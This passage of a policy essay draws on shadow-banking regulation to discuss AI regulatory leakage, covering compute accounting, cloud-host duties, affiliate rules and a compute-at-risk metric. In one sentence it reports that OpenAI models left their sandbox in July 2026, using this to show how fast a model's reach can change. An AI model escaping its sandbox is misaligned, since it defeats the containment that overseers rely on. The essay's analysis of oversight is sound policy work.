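
Even honest developers could count training compute differently. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that they should include the compute used for discarded work and for the larger "teacher" models used in distillation. Suppose a final training run takes 5 × 10²⁵ operations, abandoned versions took 3 × 10²⁵, and the teacher took 4 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above the American thresholds, but a developer that counted only the final run would report less than half of that.

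This is a serious problem for a legal threshold, because the exact number decides who has duties. It matters less for a register meant to show broad movements, and financial authorities have learned something about private credit from rough proxies. Mehta also warns that a government could use developers' reports to spy on them or punish those it dislikes. Leaving model weights and trade secrets out of the register would reduce that risk, as would legal limits on how officials could use it. Without some such data, nobody will be able to tell whether AI laws cause leakage.

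### Regulating what covered firms supply to others

Regulators dealt with conduits largely by changing the rules for the banks that guaranteed them, so no one had to supervise each conduit. For AI, this would mean putting duties on cloud companies and others that make models available.

Thomas proposes that cloud hosts, resellers and companies that build on a foreign closed model be allowed to offer it in the United States only if the version they use meets American rules. They could use an open-weight model only if it was on a register of tested models, and they would have to declare that they had not weakened its safeguards. A charge on suppliers of computing power would fund the system, so it would also cover foreign and open-weight models running on American computers.

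The obvious way around such rules is to download a model. A conduit needed its bank's guarantee each time it renewed its commercial paper, whereas someone who has downloaded a model can keep running it without renewing anything. Thomas concedes that blocking won't stop a determined user and expects the rules to work better on businesses than on individuals. The rules could themselves cause leakage if users who found hosted models too expensive or restricted began running open ones privately.

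The approach should work best before a model's release, when the developer can still decide whether to publish the weights and a cloud company can ask who is renting thousands of chips. After release, it would mainly affect law-abiding businesses and do little about criminals. It would still be useful then, because Thomas thinks businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk.

### Treating affiliates as one firm

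California already adds up the revenue of affiliated companies when it decides which developers are large. Ball and Ramakrishnan would similarly use banking law's tests of common control to deal with attempts to split spending among subsidiaries. They expect evasion to be easy to spot because so few companies can work at the frontier.

Adding up the numbers across a group may not be enough. Cetorelli and Kundu found that US banking groups strengthened their banks with equity from nonbank affiliates. Capital requirements already applied to these groups as a whole at the time. An AI group could similarly move its best safety testers from a subsidiary that adapts open models to the one that must report to the state. The reports would look better, but the group would be no safer. Nobody has reported this happening. A law could guard against it by applying safety duties to every company in the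 group that develops or adapts powerful models.

Firms that depend on each other without common control pose a harder problem. Suppose a cloud company owns 30% of a developer, supplies all its computing power and has the right to sell its models. The law may treat them as separate firms, much as accounting rules keep an independently managed credit fund off the books of the bank that lends to it. But if the law counted every large investor or supplier as an affiliate, a start-up that sold shares to a big company could take on that company's duties, which would discourage investment in new competitors.

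Thomas's power to designate firms case by case could help with obvious evasion, but it would probably be slow against a company willing to fight its designation, as regulators found with MetLife.

### Judging a rule by total risk

A bank rule can be worthwhile even if some lending moves to shadow banks, because banks hold more capital against the loans they keep. The same reasoning applies to AI, but a few careless developers outside the rules could undo much more of the benefit than in banking.

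Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 9.6%. A law that halves the risk at eight of them reduces this to 5.8%. If the law also leads two new developers to set up outside it, each with a 2% risk, the total goes back to 9.6%. In the earlier banking example, a third of all loans had to move to lenders with no capital before the benefit disappeared. Here two new firms are enough to cancel the benefit, even if they have hardly any customers. The percentages are invented, and real ones might favor the law much more.

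Nobody knows the real ones, which is the best argument against this lesson. Mehta proposes measuring how much damage a model could do with

effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

where *C* is the model's effective training compute, *A* is how independently it can act, and *R* is how many users and other systems it can affect. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1. A model with 10²⁶ operations, an *A* of 0.8 and an *R* of 0.5 scores 4 × 10²⁵. In a sealed test environment with an *R* of 0.01, the same model scores one fiftieth as much. The OpenAI models that left their sandbox in July 2026 show how quickly that second score could become wrong. Mehta would recalculate the score when a model's reach changes and set a minimum *R* for highly capable models, which helps, but only if someone notices the change in time.

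Mehta acknowledges that a critic could call such measures "estimates layered on estimates". Bank supervisors can audit a balance sheet and watch the prices investors put on a bank's debt, and AI has no equivalent of either. Developers would also have a reason to choose flattering assumptions, as banks did when they calculated their own risk weights. In response, the Basel Committee ruled that the risk-weighted assets from a bank's own models can't fall below 72.5% of the figure under the standard method. Mehta suggests standard scoring tables for AI to serve the same purpose.

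Regulators can still assess total risk without a single score. They could compare incidents at covered and uncovered developers, track how far open models trail closed ones, and check whether adapted models keep their safeguards. If incidents fell at covered developers but rose by more elsewhere, that would suggest leakage, though incidents outside the rules might rise anyway because AI use is growing so fast.
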